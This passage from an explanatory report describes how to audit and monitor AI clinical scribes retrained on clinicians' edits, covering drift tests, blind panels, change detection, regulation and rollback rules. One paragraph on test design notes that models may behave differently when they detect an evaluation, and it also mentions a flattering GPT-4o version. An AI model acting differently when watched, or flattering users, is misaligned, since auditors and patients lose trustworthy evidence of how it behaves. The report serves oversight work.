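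Auditors should compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Hedging could rise by two points at each update, too little to fail any single audit, and be 20 points higher after ten updates. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) used a suitable design for medical models retrained on their own output. Two physicians edited discharge summaries that four successive generations of a model had written for the same 25 patients, so the researchers could compare how much correction each generation needed.

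### Retraining without one group

If the audit finds that hedging has risen, the developer will want to know whose corrections caused it. The developer can find out by repeating the training without the corrections from one hospital, specialty or group of heavy users, then running the same test. Jeong and colleagues compared models in a similar way, but they removed ungrounded edits rather than the edits of particular people.

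Invented results might look like this:

| Training data | Drafts that hedge |
|---|---|
| None (old version) | 20% |
| All corrections | 26% |
| All except a random tenth | 26% |
| All except Hospital A | 21% |
| All except cardiologists | 25% |
| All except the most active tenth of users | 22% |

Hospital A seems to account for most of the rise. The random tenth is a control, because removing any data, or repeating the same training in a different random order, can change the model a little. Ideally, the control removes as many corrections as the group it is compared with. The one-point difference for cardiologists means very little, because with 770 separate cases per version, differences of up to about four points could easily be chance.

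Hospital A accounts for five of the six points and the most active users account for four. These add up to more than the total rise, possibly because many of the most active users work at Hospital A. The separate effects can also add up to less than the total. If two hospitals have the same habit, removing either one's corrections may change nothing because the model can still learn the habit from the other's, so the developer would have to remove both.

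Removing a group's data can also change what the model learns from everyone else, as Clarke and colleagues' experiments with poisoned and clean data showed. Finding that Hospital A caused the rise doesn't show that Hospital A is wrong. Its doctors may have adopted a new guideline before anyone else, or they may be following a memo from the hospital's lawyers.

Only the developer can run this test, and only if it still knows which group each correction came from. A hospital can ask to see the results, and it can run the matched cases itself if the vendor gives it access to both versions.

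### Asking outsiders to judge blind

The clinicians who supplied the corrections will tend to like a model that writes as they do, so a panel of people who didn't supply any is better placed to judge whether the change is an improvement.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* describes a workable design for a norm audit. The researchers recruited eight hospital doctors who were new to the study. Each doctor reviewed patients' records and compared 25 pairs of summaries, without knowing whether a model or a physician had written the original drafts. Two doctors judged each pair on a five-point scale, from one summary being significantly better to the other being significantly better. In a norm audit, the two texts would come from the old and new versions of the model and appear in random order.

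The panel should include people who live with the results, such as patients for clinical notes and lawyers from both sides for contracts. It's more useful to ask them which draft matches how sure the doctor sounded on the recording, or which one the patient would consider fair, than which one they prefer, because asking about preference would mostly measure taste.

This takes a lot of time. In Jeong and colleagues' comparison of summaries, nurse practitioners spent 30 hours on 90 judgments, or 20 minutes each. At that rate, three people judging 100 pairs would need 100 hours. The developer can save time by showing them only cases in which the two versions differ on a norm from the list, but the results then apply to those cases and not to the average draft. Chance can also strongly affect a small panel's results. Even if the versions were equally good, a split of at least 60 to 40 over 100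 pairs would occur about 6% of the time.

Panel members may also disagree with each other. For one quality, the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed less than they would have by chance. The developer should therefore report how each member voted, because a panel split evenly between patients and doctors is very different from one whose members mostly have no preference.

### What an audit can miss

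An audit can't test for a norm that nobody thought of. Extracting features from the data can reveal habits that nobody listed, but it misses norms that the edits never touched. Panel members should therefore have space to describe anything that seems odd, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Using a language model to judge thousands of drafts saves a lot of time, but the judge may share the audited model's bias. If both learned from similar feedback, the judge may rate a needless hedge as good medical writing. Findeis and colleagues found a related problem when they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a list of rules that contradicted its usual preferences. It applied them no better than chance, whereas GPT-4o followed the same list reasonably well. Before relying on an automatic judge, the auditor should have people mark a few hundred of the same drafts, including some written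 to break each norm.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and some have produced output saying they suspected one. This matters most in evaluations for dangerous behaviour, since a scribe has no obvious reason to hide how often it hedges. But if the audit cases are short, tidy and obviously invented, the drafts may not resemble those from a noisy clinic. Real recordings with one small change are harder to recognise as tests. The auditor can also check whether the model hedges about as often in live drafts as it did in the audit.

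### Monitoring edits after release

Hospitals need their own monitoring because vendors often update scribes without announcing it, as Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*.

Garcia-Agundez and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed one approach in *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (2026). According to Jeong and colleagues, it measures how far the signed note is from the draft in wording, meaning and clinical content, and uses these distances as rough signs of clinically meaningful edits. The three distances can differ a lot. Correcting a dose, for example, changes the clinical content but barely changes the wording. Jeong and colleagues note that such distances don't show what kind of content changed, so they can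 prompt an audit but can't replace it.

Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at San Francisco, presented the group's work at an April 2026 workshop, in slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*. The group tracks edits to the history of the illness separately from edits to the assessment and plan, which is sensible because clinicians may use the two sections very differently. Yazdany, for example, doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that section is part of how she thinks through a case. According to the slides, the average progress note grew by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters.

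Zhou and colleagues, who include Garcia-Agundez and Yazdany, tried to detect changes that nobody had predicted. A monitor that tracks only hedging will miss a change in how drafts list medications, while one that tracks everything may be slow to notice anything. Their software keeps revising its guess about what has changed and bets a small amount of imaginary money on each guess. Its wealth after note t is:

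Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + λ × rₜ)

The wealth starts at 0. The software scores each new note by how well it fits the current guess, and rₜ is that score minus the average score of a fixed set of notes from before the change. λ sets the size of the bet. An alarm goes off when the wealth reaches a threshold, such as 500.

If nothing has changed, the returns average about zero and the wealth grows by roughly one per note, so a false alarm takes about 500 notes on average. If a guess is right and λ × rₜ is 0.1 for every note, the wealth reaches 500 after 41 notes. Zhou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough set of earlier notes, the average time to a false alarm is at least as long as the threshold implies. In their experiments, 30 earlier notes were enough.

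They tried the method on drafts and edits from the San Francisco rheumatology department, using notes from 60 days before and after a known update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than monitors with a fixed target. One version, which used a language model to describe its guesses, showed that clinicians were less often restructuring notes or deleting unnecessary content. This fitted what rheumatologists said about the update, which had made the drafts shorter and better organised.

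This is only one update in one department, and everyone already knew when it had happened. An alarm also doesn't show whether a change is good. Zhou and colleagues warn that the language model may describe something that accompanied the real cause. Someone still has to compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

### What regulators require when a model changes

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can get future changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the specific changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. The FDA has had this power since December 2022 and finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan to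 retrain on grounded edits, with fixed test cases and a limit on each change, comes much closer to what the agency asks for than a plan to learn from whatever users correct, which would probably be too vague.

These plans are available now, but only for medical devices, and vendors generally market scribes as documentation tools that don't need FDA review. The agency is still considering how to regulate generative AI. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three deployed AI scribes, cites an August 2026 FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments open until 19 October.

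Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. A scribe that hedges more with each round of retraining closely matches this description. The article sets no limit on how much drift is acceptable.

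Article 15 doesn't apply to these systems yet. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. Many scribes may fall outside both groups. Most document review by law firms would too, because the Act's list covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law but not AI that helps one side's lawyers. It is also debatable whether a model that its vendor retrains every few months "continues to learn" between releases.

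For most of the tools that learn from professionals' corrections, then, customers will have to rely heavily on contracts. A hospital or law firm can require in its contract notice of each update, access to the audit results and the right to stay on the old version for a while.

### Deciding to release, and when to go back

The release record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. It should identify the new model and the one it replaces, the sources of the corrections, each group's share of them, and the filters and weights the developer used. It should also include the list of norms, every test result including the failures, any tests the developer skipped, the panel's votes, and the names of those who approved the release or objected to it. *SMART*, a framework for documenting clinical AI, adds a history of changes that outsiders can verify, so that nobody can quietly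 rewrite the record after something goes wrong. *SMART* also states that good documentation doesn't certify a model as safe.

The developer should set the thresholds for a rollback before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends basing thresholds on each organisation's own baseline and revisiting them as the tool's use and the patient mix change.

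In the pilot at Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 8.3% of the words in family practice notes and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) notes. Suppose a hospital has only these two specialties, and otolaryngology's share of the notes grows from 10% to 20%. If we treat the medians as averages, the overall edit rate rises from 10.9% to 13.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. Thresholds should therefore apply within each specialty.

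| What happens after release | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm that the model invents doses, results or billed minutes more often than the old version did | Roll back immediately |
| Live drafts show a forbidden norm more often than the agreed limit | Roll back, and find out why the audit missed it |
| Edits jump in one specialty | Restore the old version for that specialty while someone investigates |
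| Edits fall sharply | Compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings before calling it an improvement |
| The monitor raises an alarm but nobody has found any harm | Investigate by a fixed deadline |

Each response needs a named person with the time and authority to carry it out. Lee describes much current monitoring as dashboards that no one has the staff to act on. The developer should also practise a rollback before the release, because a model that worked in March may not accept the input format the scribe uses in September.
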